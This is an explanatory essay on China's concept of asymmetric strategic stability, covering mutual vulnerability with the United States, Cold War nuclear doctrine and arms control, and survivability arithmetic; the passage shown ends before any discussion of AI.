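# Asymmetric strategic stability: China's idea of nuclear balance, the mutual vulnerability it needs, and what AI could do to it

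## Nuclear retaliation and the US-Soviet balance

Strategic stability is a situation in which rivals have little incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons or to race in building them. American strategists developed the idea during the Cold War for the United States and the Soviet Union, whose nuclear forces became very large and roughly equal. Asymmetric strategic stability is strategic stability between rivals who have unequal forces but can each still retaliate against the other. Chinese strategists use the term for what China has, or wants, with the United States. Both ideas depend on mutual vulnerability, meaning that neither side can prevent a painful nuclear retaliation by the other. Chinese writers take much of their vocabulary from the US-Soviet balance, and their idea differs from it mainly in not requiring similar numbers of weapons.

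### What survives a first strike

Suppose two countries, A and B, each have 100 missiles with three nuclear warheads apiece, and A is thinking of attacking. If A fires at B's cities, B can fire 300 warheads back at A's. To have any hope of success, A has to destroy B's missiles before B can use them. Such an attack is a first strike, and targeting an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities is called counterforce. B's retaliation with its surviving missiles is a second strike.

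Suppose A fires two warheads at each of B's 100 missiles, which carry three warheads each, and each of A's warheads has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target. (The figures are invented, but the reasoning is standard.) Each missile has a 4 per cent chance (0.2 × 0.2) of escaping both warheads, so on average four survive, with twelve warheads between them. A could therefore lose twelve cities even after destroying 96 per cent of B's missiles. The actual number of survivors could be higher or lower than four, but if the misses are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.96 to the hundredth power, or less than 2 per cent. Even if A cut each missile's chance of escape to 1 per cent, it would have only about a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. First-strike uncertainty is an attacker's inability to be confident that a first strike would leave no survivors.

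Survivability is the chance that a nuclear weapon and the means to order its use outlast a first strike. B cannot use its four missiles unless someone with authority learns of the attack and gets an order through to the crews. The people, sensors and communications that make this possible are called command and control. A may find a few dozen radars, bunkers and transmitters easier to destroy than 100 missiles.

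A could also try to shoot down the missiles B fires back. Defences able to stop ten warheads would be nearly useless against 300, but they would stop most of an attack with twelve. Counterforce and missile defence can therefore do more together than either can alone for damage limitation, a policy of reducing the harm an opponent's retaliation could do, because counterforce leaves fewer warheads to intercept. For the same reason, a country with a small force has reason to worry about interceptors that a country with a large one could ignore.

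Crisis stability is the absence of pressure to escalate or strike first during a crisis. If B expects to lose nearly all its missiles to a first strike, it has a reason to fire early, and A, knowing this, has a reason to fire even earlier. Arms-race stability is the absence of pressure to build more weapons in response to a rival's buildup. If A adds warheads or interceptors in peacetime, B needs more missiles to keep the same ability to retaliate, and A may then build more to counter those missiles. *US-China Mutual Vulnerability* (Santoro, 2022) notes that American strategists typically mean these two things by strategic stability, though the US government had not officially defined the term.

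### Silos, mobile launchers, submarines and aircraft

How much of a nuclear force survives an attack depends heavily on where its owner keeps it. A silo is a reinforced underground shaft that holds one missile. Satellites can find it and it never moves, so it survives only if the attacking warhead fails or explodes too far away. Glaser and Fetter observe in *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (2016) that more accurate missiles have made the United States better able to destroy fixed targets. A country can compensate by building so many silos that an attacker must use a large part of its own force to destroy them.

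A country can also adopt launch on warning, firing its missiles after it detects an incoming attack but before the attack lands. The United States and Russia both have warning systems that allow this. Both look for confirmation from two independent kinds of sensor before ordering a retaliatory launch, according to *World nuclear forces*, the annual count by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI (Kristensen and Korda 2026). Leaders would have to decide within minutes, on evidence that could be wrong.

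Mobile launchers and submarines rely on concealment instead. A mobile launcher is usually a heavy truck that can leave its garrison and hide, and a missile submarine hides in the ocean. Neither can withstand much, so an attacker needs to know their location more than it needs accurate missiles. An attacker that could track every truck and submarine would face an easier task than one attacking silos. Strategists generally regard submarines at sea as the hardest to find, but a submarine in port is as exposed as any building, and a submerged one is harder to send orders to.

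Bombers are the most exposed nuclear forces while they sit on a runway. They survive by taking off in time or scattering to other airfields, and their main advantage is that leaders can recall them. The United States took its bombers off alert in 1992 and put their weapons into storage. In 2025, Ukraine damaged several of Russia's roughly 67 strategic bombers with only conventionally armed drones, and Kristensen and Korda put the remaining fleet at about 60. During that year Russia dispersed many of the aircraft from their two home bases to three other airfields. Both the United States and Russia keep land-based missiles, sea-based missiles and bombers partly because no single improvement in an attacker's weapons would defeat all three.

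### Assured destruction

Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, initially favoured counterforce. In his "No Cities" speech of June 1962, he argued that the goal in a nuclear war should be "destruction of the enemy's military forces, not of his civilian population". The speech caused an uproar, and he soon played the idea down. Assured destruction replaced it as the standard. In a *Draft Memorandum* to President Johnson, McNamara defined this as the "clear and unmistakable ability" to destroy the societies of the Soviet Union, China or both, even after a surprise attack. The definition included China, which first tested a nuclear weapon in 1964 and was far weaker than the Soviet Union.

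According to Glaser and Fetter, McNamara also required that the United States be able to destroy 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry in retaliation. American analysts calculated that 200 one-megaton warheads would be enough (a megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT). These figures were based mostly on a judgement that each further warhead would add little to the destruction, rather than on an estimate of what Soviet leaders could bear. The analysts counted mainly the effects of blast. Later studies that included fire found that 70 such warheads could kill a fifth of the Soviet population, and 40 could kill a fifth of the American population.

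When both sides meet this standard, the result is mutually assured destruction (MAD), in which each can destroy the other's society even after absorbing a first strike. MAD is a stronger condition than mutual vulnerability, because retaliation can be painful enough to deter an attack without destroying a society.

A country can retaliate effectively without matching its opponent's arsenal. Two hundred warheads that survive and reach their targets do the same damage whether the opponent owns 300 or 30,000. A larger opponent can destroy more of them beforehand, but a country can respond by hiding its weapons better as well as by building more. Yet the Soviet strategic arsenal eventually passed 10,000 warheads. Counterforce, the targeting of an opponent's nuclear forces, explains a good part of the excess, because every missile one side built gave the other a new target. Glaser and Fetter fault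 Washington in particular for spending heavily on the means to destroy Soviet forces long after it had lost any realistic prospect of limiting the damage to the United States.

### The treaty against defence, and the ceilings

In the 1960s the US military wanted an anti-ballistic missile system called Nike-X. McNamara doubted that it would work, be worth its cost or help to deter anyone. The State Department's Office of the Historian records wide agreement inside the government that no such system could fully protect the country. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, pressed for Nike-X anyway, citing ambiguous intelligence about a Soviet installation, the Tallinn system, as proof of hostile intent. Further intelligence showed that the Tallinn system was weak and posed no major threat to American assured destruction. Arms-race instability often takes this form, with one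 side using uncertain evidence of the other's defences to argue for building its own.

The two governments dealt with the problem by treaty. President Johnson had raised strategic arms control with the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967. The breakthrough came in 1971, when Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, and the Soviet ambassador agreed through a private channel to negotiate offence and defence separately. In Moscow in May 1972, Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed an interim agreement on offensive missiles, known as SALT I, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The ABM Treaty banned nationwide missile defence and, after a 1974 protocol, allowed each country one site with at most 100 interceptors.

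Each government thus agreed to leave its own population vulnerable to the other's missiles. Brad Roberts, a former Pentagon official who contributed a chapter to Santoro's volume, says the treaty "codified" MAD. By his account, Washington accepted this reluctantly because it valued reducing the pressure to strike first in a crisis more than anything it might gain from further competition between offence and defence. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. Perkovich (2022), in *Engaging China on Strategic Stability and Mutual Vulnerability*, calls this the most portentous case of Washington abandoning an arms control agreement.

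SALT I limited the number of launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. The United States kept competing by fitting missiles with several warheads that could be aimed at separate targets, a technology known as MIRV. This partly undermined the limit on launchers. A could send two warheads against each of B's 100 missiles only because its own missiles carried three each. With one warhead per missile, A would have needed 200 missiles for the same attack and would have used up its own arsenal.

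The requirement for equal forces came largely from Congress. Senator Henry Jackson attached an amendment to its approval of the 1972 agreements, insisting that no future agreement leave the United States with lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. Parity then became a political condition of American arms control, regardless of how many weapons assured destruction required. Later agreements helped shrink the world's stockpile from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, according to NTI, an American non-profit organisation.

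The last of them, New START, entered into force in 2011. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed launchers and 800 launchers in total each. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) describes this as the first time since 1972 that no treaty has capped strategic nuclear weapons. If both countries loaded every missile and bomber with as many warheads as it can carry, their deployed arsenals could nearly double, though the Federation thinks they are highly unlikely to load that many.

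China was a factor in the treaty's end, although it was never a party to it. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, names Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern over China's growing arsenal as key obstacles to an extension. The day after the treaty expired, Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate" (RFE/RL, 2026).

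### Being vulnerable, accepting it and saying so

Calling two countries mutually vulnerable can mean that neither is able to stop the other's retaliation. It can also mean that a government has made this fact the basis of its force planning and given up trying to escape it, or that it has told its rival that it accepts the condition. A country can be vulnerable without doing either. For most of the Cold War, the United States could fairly be described as vulnerable, but it spent billions trying not to be and said nothing definite about its vulnerability or its efforts to escape it.

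Heather Williams, also in Santoro's volume, examined the documents scholars most often cite as American admissions. One is the Basic Principles of Relations, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed at the 1972 summit. The Soviet foreign minister had handed Kissinger a draft a month earlier, and Kissinger kept it from the rest of the administration. Nixon then had a pledge not to use nuclear weapons taken out because he worried about how allies would react. Some European governments feared that a lower risk of nuclear war would make a conventional attack on them more likely. The final text commits both countries to "do their utmost" to prevent nuclear war, but it mentions neither mutual vulnerability nor nuclear parity.

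The other document is the joint statement that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev issued at Geneva in November 1985, which said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." They added that neither side would seek military superiority, which is about as close as Washington came to an explicit admission. But two days earlier Reagan had told Gorbachev that there was something "uncivilized" about mutual assured destruction. He was also promoting the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a missile shield meant to end it. Williams concludes that everything else Reagan was saying makes an otherwise explicit statement ambiguous.

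War plans are better evidence of policy than communiqués, and they support the same conclusion. McNamara himself never relied on assured destruction alone. According to a Pentagon synopsis, *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, he asked for forces that could both destroy an attacker "as a viable society" and limit the damage to the United States and its allies. In July 1980, eight years after the ABM Treaty, President Carter signed Presidential Directive 59, which called for plans and capabilities for "fighting successfully" if deterrence failed. The CIA judged in 1982 that Soviet leaders had not accepted mutual vulnerability as a desirable or permanent arrangement. Brendan Green and Austin Long, whom Williams cites, found that those leaders were unsure they could keep a secure second strike indefinitely, at a time when warheads numbered in the tens of thousands.

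Roberts holds that the United States has accepted mutual vulnerability with Moscow as a principle since 1972, while Williams holds that it never accepted it in practice and never explicitly said that it did. The evidence supports Roberts on defence, since Washington limited its defences by treaty for thirty years, but it supports Williams on offence, since American planners kept looking for ways to destroy Soviet weapons before they could be used.

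Governments can endorse the Geneva sentence without giving up any counterforce weapons, which makes it easy to repeat. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed it in 2021, and all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including China, did so in January 2022. Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin used it again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Reuters's *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three leaders also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but gave no date for it and announced no arms control talks.

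### American, Russian and Chinese warheads in 2026

Comparisons of nuclear forces often mix different counts. A deployed warhead sits on a missile or at a base with operational forces. A country's military stockpile adds the warheads in storage that it could deploy after some preparation. The total inventory also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Kristensen and Korda give these estimates for January 2026:

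| Country | Deployed | In storage | Military stockpile | Retired | Total inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| China | about 34 (uncertain) | 586 | 620 | none | 620 |

The American and Russian figures for deployed warheads exceed New START's limit of 1,550, but this does not imply a violation, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead and left out shorter-range weapons. The American figure of 1,770 includes about 300 weapons at bomber bases and 100 to 120 bombs in Europe.

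The United States has about six times as many warheads in its stockpile as China, and Russia has about seven times as many. The United States also has more than fifty times as many deployed warheads as China, but that ratio is a poor guide to what China could fire in a crisis. China keeps most of its warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime, but it has long had procedures for loading them in a crisis.

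## What Chinese writers mean by asymmetric strategic stability

In 2021 Hu Gaochen, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, described two inequalities between Chinese and American nuclear forces. The United States had more warheads (Hu used estimates of 5,800 American and 320 Chinese), and it kept many of them ready for immediate use, while China did not. Hu and other Chinese writers argue that the two countries can have a stable relationship despite these inequalities, as long as each can retaliate after a first strike. Kaufman and Waidelich (2023), in *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence*, pieced this argument together from about four dozen Chinese texts. They wrote it for CNA, an American research organisation that works mainly for the US government.

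The texts Kaufman and Waidelich studied date mostly from 2017 to 2022 and include journal articles, conference papers, official documents and military academy textbooks. Some of the writers were researchers at institutes of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and others were civilian scholars or recent doctoral students. Kaufman and Waidelich chose texts to capture a range of views, not to form a representative sample, and where possible they highlighted writers in a position to know or influence official thinking. When they report that most authors hold a view, they mean most authors in their selection, so the study cannot show how common that view is among Chinese strategists or whether China's leaders share it. They also relied on openly published work, whose writers have reasons not to contradict government policy in print.

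### From "an asymmetric pattern" to a fixed term

The idea of asymmetric strategic stability predates the term. In *An Investigation of China–U.S. Strategic Stability* (2008), the physicist and arms control specialist Li Bin and the PLA officer Nie Hongyi argued that the American theory of strategic stability assumed two powers of similar strength and could not be applied directly to a world dominated by the United States. They set out to describe stability "under an asymmetric pattern".

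Later authors used several labels. Zou Zhibo and Liu Wei, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote in 2019 about an "asymmetric strategic balance" (*feiduichenxing zhanlüe pingheng*, 非对称性战略平衡). Hu's 2021 article has "asymmetric nuclear stability" (*buduichen he wending*, 不对称核稳定) in its title. Kaufman and Waidelich treat these as one idea, which they call asymmetric strategic stability.

Most of the writers in the CNA study define strategic stability, or *zhanlüe wending* (战略稳定), much as Americans do, in terms of crisis stability and arms-race stability. Zou and Liu add that crisis stability depends on communication channels that the two governments have set up beforehand and can use to return relations to their earlier state. Arms-race stability, in their view, depends on each side building weapons in a "limited and transparent" way, without seeking superiority, and recognising that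 the other's weapons will not upset the balance.

### Four conditions

Asymmetric strategic stability refers to a balance between unequal nuclear forces. Chinese authors call the United States and Russia "great" nuclear powers and put China among the "medium" ones, with France, Britain, India and Pakistan. Kaufman and Waidelich infer that "great" means thousands of warheads and "medium" means hundreds. The inequality doesn't itself contribute to stability, and it makes a first strike by the stronger side easier. Chinese authors use "symmetric strategic stability" for a balance between roughly equal forces, and Hu gives India and Pakistan as a present-day example.

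Each side must also have a second-strike capability. Nobody doubts America's, so in practice this condition is about China's. Enough Chinese weapons must survive an attack to inflict sufficient punishment, and American leaders must believe that enough would survive. Chinese authors disagree about how many weapons that takes. Zou and Liu recommend "strategic transparency and tactical secrecy", meaning that China would make clear that it can and will retaliate but keep secret how it produces, deploys and would use its weapons. Li Bin recalls in Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* that China once relied on "quantitative ambiguity". Its arsenal was so small that hiding the number of weapons helped protect them, because an attacker could not be sure of having found them all. But an American planner who does not know how many missiles China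 has may prepare for the highest plausible figure.

Chinese authors put most stress on the condition that the stronger side must not threaten the weaker side's second strike. Li Bin writes in the Brookings essay that the two countries could maintain asymmetric strategic stability if the United States accepted China's ability to retaliate as a fact and gave up damage limitation against it. This would still allow some defences. Hu distinguishes "point defences" (*dian fangyu*, 点防御), which protect a capital, a command centre or a missile site, from a defence of the whole national territory. Hu considers point defences stabilising because they help a country's means of retaliation survive, and a nationwide defence destabilising because it stops the other side's retaliation from arriving. The ABM Treaty made a similar distinction with its exception for a single site.

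In return, the weaker side gives up parity. None of the texts in the CNA study recommended that China match the American arsenal. A report on a 2016 meeting of Chinese and American experts, cited by Kaufman and Waidelich, said the Chinese seemed to use the term partly to reassure Americans on this point. But giving up parity commits China to much less than accepting a ceiling would, since China could triple its stockpile of 620 warheads and still have only about half as many as the United States. Li Bin holds that growth in China's arsenal generally helps stability because it secures China's ability to retaliate.

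Kaufman and Waidelich also find that Chinese writers assume, usually without saying so, that "like strikes like". If only nuclear weapons can destroy nuclear weapons, everyone can tell who struck first and what would count as retaliation. Conventional missiles, cyberattacks and anti-satellite weapons undermine this assumption if they can disable a nuclear force. Zou and Liu argue that a country could use such weapons to disarm its opponent, with the same effect as a nuclear first strike.

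### When the stronger side does not hold back

Suppose B has 100 missiles with one warhead each, and a first strike by A would destroy 90 per cent of them. (These figures are invented too.) If A then builds ten perfect interceptors, they can stop all ten surviving warheads. For ten to get through again, B needs 20 surviving missiles. At the same rate of loss, that means starting with 200, or ten more missiles for each interceptor. In general, if a share *s* of B's *N* missiles survives and A has *I* interceptors, *sN* − *I* warheads arrive, and B must add *I*/*s* missiles to cancel out the interceptors. B could also hide its missiles better. If 20 per cent of them survived instead of 10, the original 100 would be enough.

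Li and Nie argued that a slight increase in Chinese missiles would probably not offset even a few American interceptors, because a first strike would destroy most of the new missiles. They preferred decoys and other cheap countermeasures, and they doubted that the interceptors of the time would work in a real war. But Chinese leaders could not be certain that they would fail and would want a margin for error, so even an American defence that does not work could lead China to build more weapons.

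Li and Nie also describe a cause of arms building other than feeling threatened. When Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983, China and the United States were in effect on the same side, and Li and Nie think it unlikely that China saw the programme as a direct threat. Chinese scientists nevertheless urged their leaders to keep up with the technology, and the government set up a national research programme, the 863 Plan. In *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (Li and Zhao 2016), Li Bin attributes such decisions to a fear of "technical lagging", in which another country masters a military technology that China does not understand. China may study a weapon for this reason and then not deploy it, as happened with the neutron bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to kill mainly by radiation. If Li is right, American restraint in deploying weapons would not by itself stop Chinese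 research into them.

Chinese writers disagree more about what would happen in a crisis. According to Kaufman and Waidelich, many expect that weakening China's second strike would tempt both sides to attack early. Hu makes this point about submarines, whose commanders could have to choose between firing their missiles and losing them if American forces were hunting the submarines. Jiang Tianjiao, of Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote in 2021 that a weaker country might be forced to adopt a strategy of using nuclear weapons first if conventional weapons threatened its small arsenal.

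Li and Nie think a United States that felt safe from retaliation would be more likely to threaten China than to attack it. A mistaken belief among American leaders that they could disarm China would be enough for this to happen. Li and Nie point out that nuclear powers did badly in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons, even though classic theory would have predicted their use. They attribute this restraint to the nuclear taboo, an international norm against using the weapons. But a threat loses force if a taboo makes the threatening country unlikely to carry it out. Li and Nie assert that coercion would still work but do not explain why. The three wars are also poor guides to a conflict over something that either government considers vital.

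Hu's title accuses the United States of "strategic opportunism" (*zhanlüe jihui zhuyi*, 战略机会主义). Hu probably means that Washington could have a stable relationship with China but keeps looking for a chance to escape retaliation. Hu's concerns about national missile defence and attacks on submarines fit that reading. This goes further than saying that American weapons weaken China's second strike, because it attributes a purpose to them. Washington has said that its homeland missile defence was not directed at China, but Hu's argument about its effects would hold even if that were true.

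### Comparison with the US-Soviet model

| | US-Soviet model | Asymmetric strategic stability |
|---|---|---|
| Size of forces | Very large and roughly equal | Unequal, with no need for parity |
| Damage required | Destruction of the other society | Retaliation that the other side would find unbearable |
| Who must show restraint | Both sides, in similar ways | Mainly the stronger side, which must leave the weaker side's second strike alone |
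| What arms control should limit | Launchers and warheads at equal levels, and missile defence | Anything that threatens a second strike, including missile defence and some conventional weapons |
| No first use | Not part of the model | Closely tied to it, because a secure second strike makes the pledge affordable |

Chinese authors have in mind the model in the middle column, although Washington and Moscow often departed from it. Zou and Liu describe the two Cold War forces as "symmetric and balanced", each able to destroy the other's country.

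The largest practical difference concerns arms control. Equal ceilings suited two countries with similar arsenals. For the United States and China, an equal ceiling at the American level would not restrict China's current arsenal, and a freeze at present levels would keep China inferior while leaving American defences free to grow. Zou and Liu say that nuclear stability depends mainly on removing the incentive for a disarming first strike, and they want treaties to protect each side's ability to retaliate. Such treaties would suit China, since they would place most of the new limits on the United States. They also have a precedent in the ABM Treaty.

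Chinese authors do not reject the rest of the Cold War record. In *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, Wu Riqiang, a missile designer turned political scientist, concludes from the US-Soviet negotiations that regular dialogue and openness about new weapons helped the two governments avoid miscalculation. Wu proposes that Beijing draw on their experience. Jiang considers the Cold War order over but writes in *What is nuclear order?* (2026) that nothing has yet replaced it.

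### Why many authors separate mutual vulnerability from MAD

Many Chinese authors distinguish mutual vulnerability (*xianghu cuiruo*, 相互脆弱) from mutually assured destruction, or MAD (*xianghu quebao cuihui*, 相互确保摧毁). Western writers often use both terms for the US-Soviet case, and both fit, since MAD is a stronger condition that includes mutual vulnerability. Lu Yin, a researcher at the PLA's National Defence University, and several others note that only countries with massive arsenals can achieve MAD. If stability required MAD, China would have to build a far larger force or admit that it had no stable relationship with the United States.

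Western specialists often describe China's policy as assured retaliation, a strategy of keeping a force that can survive a first strike and inflict unacceptable damage in return. Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel used that term in a widely cited 2015 article. Kaufman and Waidelich found the term only once in the Chinese texts they studied, in a reference to that article, whereas "mutual vulnerability" appeared constantly. China can adopt assured retaliation by itself, but mutual vulnerability is a condition between two countries, and the Chinese writers want the United States to leave it in place.

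Chinese writers are less certain that the condition already exists. Hu writes that most scholars who believe China's deterrent is effective describe the relationship as one of mutual vulnerability, but this leaves out scholars who doubt the deterrent. Li Bin writes in the Brookings essay that Chinese research has found the country's ability to retaliate "indeed limited". So for some of these writers, asymmetric strategic stability is more a goal than a description of the current relationship.

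### *Weishe* and two kinds of deterrence

The usual Chinese word for deterrence, *weishe* (威慑), is broader than the English one. American theorists distinguish deterrence, using a threat to stop an opponent from doing something, from compellence, using one to make an opponent act. Li Bin explains *weishe* as using force to make the other side feel fear, whatever the purpose, and thinks "coercion" is often a better translation. Some Chinese authors, however, use *weishe* only to mean deterrence in the American sense. Li has counted nine Chinese terms that experts use for deterrence, compellence and coercion, often in overlapping ways.

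In Li and Zhao, Li argues that the American distinction between deterrence and compellence breaks down when a conflict escalates by steps. Suppose a country seizes territory with conventional forces and then threatens to use nuclear weapons if its opponent tries to take the territory back. On its own, the nuclear threat looks like deterrence because it protects the existing situation, but together with the invasion it is compellence because it forces the opponent to accept a loss. Chinese scholars tend to look at the whole sequence, which helps explain why they and their government have criticised "nuclear deterrence" even though China keeps nuclear weapons to deter attack. In a 1995 white paper, the government objected specifically to deterrence "based on the first use of nuclear weapons".

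The word is so broad that it can also make China's intentions harder to judge. In 2019 four PLA researchers proposed measuring China's strategic deterrence by how well the armed forces could stop hostile powers from obstructing its strategic objectives. That goes well beyond preventing a nuclear attack. An American reader could reasonably wonder whether China would use a secure second-strike capability only to prevent nuclear war, or also to gain freedom of action in a conventional one.

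Chinese writers also distinguish pure deterrence (*chun weishe*, 纯威慑) from warfighting deterrence (*shizhan weishe*, 实战威慑). In pure deterrence, a country keeps nuclear weapons only to threaten massive retaliation, including against cities, so that nobody uses them. In warfighting deterrence, a country prepares to use them in limited ways against military targets and treats the effects as at least partly controllable. Nearly all the writers in the CNA study who discuss this say the United States now favours warfighting deterrence. In 2019, four writers at the PLA Rocket Force's engineering university cited smaller American warheads as evidence, arguing that such weapons lower the threshold for nuclear use.

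Asymmetric strategic stability fits well with pure deterrence. If both sides instead prepared for limited nuclear war, each would start to base the number of warheads it needs on the number of military targets, and the weaker side would find it harder to do without parity.

### Vulnerability and no first use

China has pledged to use nuclear weapons only after a nuclear attack on it. Kaufman and Waidelich report that the Chinese writers they read think mutual vulnerability has made this policy possible. If American leaders expect that China could still retaliate after a first strike, China does not have to threaten first use to deter them. The pledge may in turn help stability by giving the United States one less reason to strike early. Outsiders cannot verify the pledge, though keeping warheads apart from their missiles makes it more believable.

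A country that plans to fire only in retaliation has to absorb a first strike, so its weapons' ability to survive matters more than their readiness to launch. In 2018, two researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences compared mobile launchers, silos, submarines and bombers. They found that mobile launchers gave the best value under a no-first-use policy, while silos did better for a country that planned to fire first or launch on warning.

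A conventional attack on China's nuclear forces is the hardest case for the no-first-use pledge. Taken literally, the pledge would forbid a nuclear response even if China were losing the weapons it needs for retaliation. Luo Xi, also of the Academy of Military Sciences, wrote in 2018 that the United States does not know whether China would keep the pledge in that case, and suggested that a first-use policy could in principle help restore stability. The same year Pan Zhenqiang, a retired general, described growing interest in such a change among a small minority who worried that China could not otherwise "deter the powerful enemy". Kaufman and Waidelich found a small but persistent debate. According to the texts they studied, the vast majority of Chinese scholars and policymakers remained committed to no first use.

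### Two schools, and the government's own usage

In the Brookings essay, Li Bin divides Chinese experts into two schools. A comprehensive school, in which he places Men Honghua of Tongji University, treats strategic stability as the stability of countries' overall relationships, with nuclear weapons as one factor among many. This view is influential among diplomats and scholars of international relations. The other school, in which Li places himself and Lu Yin, keeps the term's original meaning from nuclear strategy. Li says its academic influence is narrower. Asymmetric strategic stability belongs mainly to this nuclear-only school.

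PLA institutions have produced work of both kinds. Li Jingping and Lu Yin both write from the National Defence University, but Li's *中美战略稳定初探* ("A Preliminary Study of China-US Strategic Stability") looks "beyond strategic weapons" and begins with the economic and political weight of the two countries. Individual authors do not always keep to one approach either. In her chapter of Li and Zhao, Lu observes that even arms control specialists in China find it hard to understand the China-US relationship through nuclear issues alone. She describes proposals for a "grand strategic stability" that would add trade in civilian nuclear energy and cooperation against nuclear terrorism.

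This division helps explain why American accounts disagree. A contributor to Santoro's volume wrote that Chinese strategists generally define strategic stability to include almost all of national security and foreign policy. Kaufman and Waidelich found that most of the Chinese authors they studied defined it by crisis stability and arms-race stability. Both could be right, since Kaufman and Waidelich drew on texts about military deterrence, which are likely to over-represent the nuclear-only school.

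The government has generally used the term more broadly than that school does. Lu Yin collected official statements from 2009 and 2013 and found that they referred to "global" stability or balance, without directly mentioning stability between particular countries. The statements did include some of the scholars' demands. In 2009, Yang Jiechi, then foreign minister, called for nuclear powers to commit to no first use and for countries not to build missile defences that undermine stability.

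In May 2026 Xi Jinping proposed to Donald Trump in Beijing that the two countries define their relationship as one of "constructive strategic stability" (*jianshexing zhanlüe wending*, 建设性战略稳定). Trump agreed and the White House confirmed the phrase, according to *Da Wei discusses the constructive strategic stability between China and the United States* (2026), a notice from a security studies centre at Tsinghua. The phrase belongs to the comprehensive school. Shen Yi of Fudan University argues that it extends strategic stability to politics, economics, technology and global governance, according to a summary by China Policy, a research firm. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* notes that Wang Yi, the foreign minister, used the phrase in his statement on the summit without mentioning nuclear arms control.

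Perkovich argued in 2022 that the ideas of strategic stability and mutual vulnerability could help significantly if the US and Chinese governments both embraced them and interpreted them similarly. In 2026 the two governments adopted the same phrase but meant different things by it. Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations compared their accounts of the summit and found that Washington presented a set of practical deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine.

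Asymmetric strategic stability is therefore better understood as a scholars' theory that overlaps considerably with Chinese policy than as the policy itself. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations* reports that China keeps its no-first-use policy, says it holds its arsenal to the minimum that national security requires, and has long wanted the United States to accept mutual vulnerability. But the government never defines that minimum, so it can grow, and it does not commit China to staying inferior. In 2022 Xi told the armed forces to build a "strong system of strategic deterrence", a phrase that fits a wider ambition at least as well as it fits a minimum arsenal. Tong Zhao, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), asked whether China still held to the limited goal of nuclear stability with the United States, given its buildup and its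 growing interest in launching missiles while under attack.

### How much of the theory is Chinese

Most parts of the idea came from abroad. Kaufman and Waidelich found that the Chinese writers they studied drew heavily on Western Cold War theory and often cited it. Several credited Henry Kissinger with the standard account of deterrence as capability, resolve and communication. The distinction between pure and warfighting deterrence is also Western, though Chinese scholars have used it since at least 1988. Li and Nie based their framework partly on the American scholar Charles Glaser's work on offence and defence, and took the nuclear taboo from Western international relations theory. The claim that a small force can deter a large one recurs in the work of Bernard Brodie, Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, three of the best-known American theorists of deterrence.

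Chinese authors' main contribution is a way of combining these parts. They made the unequal case, which Western writers seldom name, a separate model, gave the stronger country most of the duty of restraint, and tied the arrangement to no first use. The concern with falling behind in technology is more distinctively Chinese. In Li and Zhao, Li Bin connects it to a habit of analysing dangerous situations, including China's own backwardness, whereas American analysts look for an enemy with the capability and intent to do harm.

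Chinese writers also kept the two-country focus of the Cold War theory they were revising. Kaufman and Waidelich point out that these writers concentrate on an American first strike and a Chinese second strike. The writers do not consider whether China would need weapons in reserve after retaliating, in case another nuclear power took advantage of its exhausted arsenal. A planner who worried about that would want a larger force than China needs for mutual vulnerability with the United States alone.

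## How small a surviving force can deter

The number of nuclear weapons China needs for mutual vulnerability depends on how likely it must be to retaliate after a first strike and how much damage the retaliation must do. McNamara's standard for the United States, an unmistakable ability to land about 200 one-megaton warheads, was demanding on both counts. For decades China's leaders set no such figures. *Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu, 2013) argues that they settled for a chance of retaliation, and that a large enough chance deters, whereas Western scholars often say they wanted retaliation to be close to certain. In 2006 two American political scientists, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, argued that the United States could disarm China, in which case China's small force would deter very little.

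### The chance that nothing arrives

Suppose a country has *N* nuclear missiles with one warhead each. Each missile has a probability *s* of surviving a first strike, and each survivor has a probability *q* of getting past the attacker's missile defences. The chance that a particular missile reaches its target is then *sq*, and the chance that it does not is 1 − *sq*. If the fate of one missile has no bearing on the fate of the others, the chance that none arrives is:

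(1 − *sq*)^*N*

With 20 missiles, a 10 per cent survival rate and no defences, this comes to 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12 per cent. Defences that stop half the survivors raise it to 36 per cent. The table compares this force with one of 100 missiles and adds the chance that at least five warheads arrive. (The survival and interception rates are invented.)

| Missiles | Survivors stopped by defences | Average number arriving | Chance that none arrives | Chance that at least five arrive |
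|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | none | 2 | 12% | 4% |
| 20 | half | 1 | 36% | 0.3% |
| 100 | none | 10 | below 0.01% | 98% |
| 100 | half | 5 | 0.6% | 56% |

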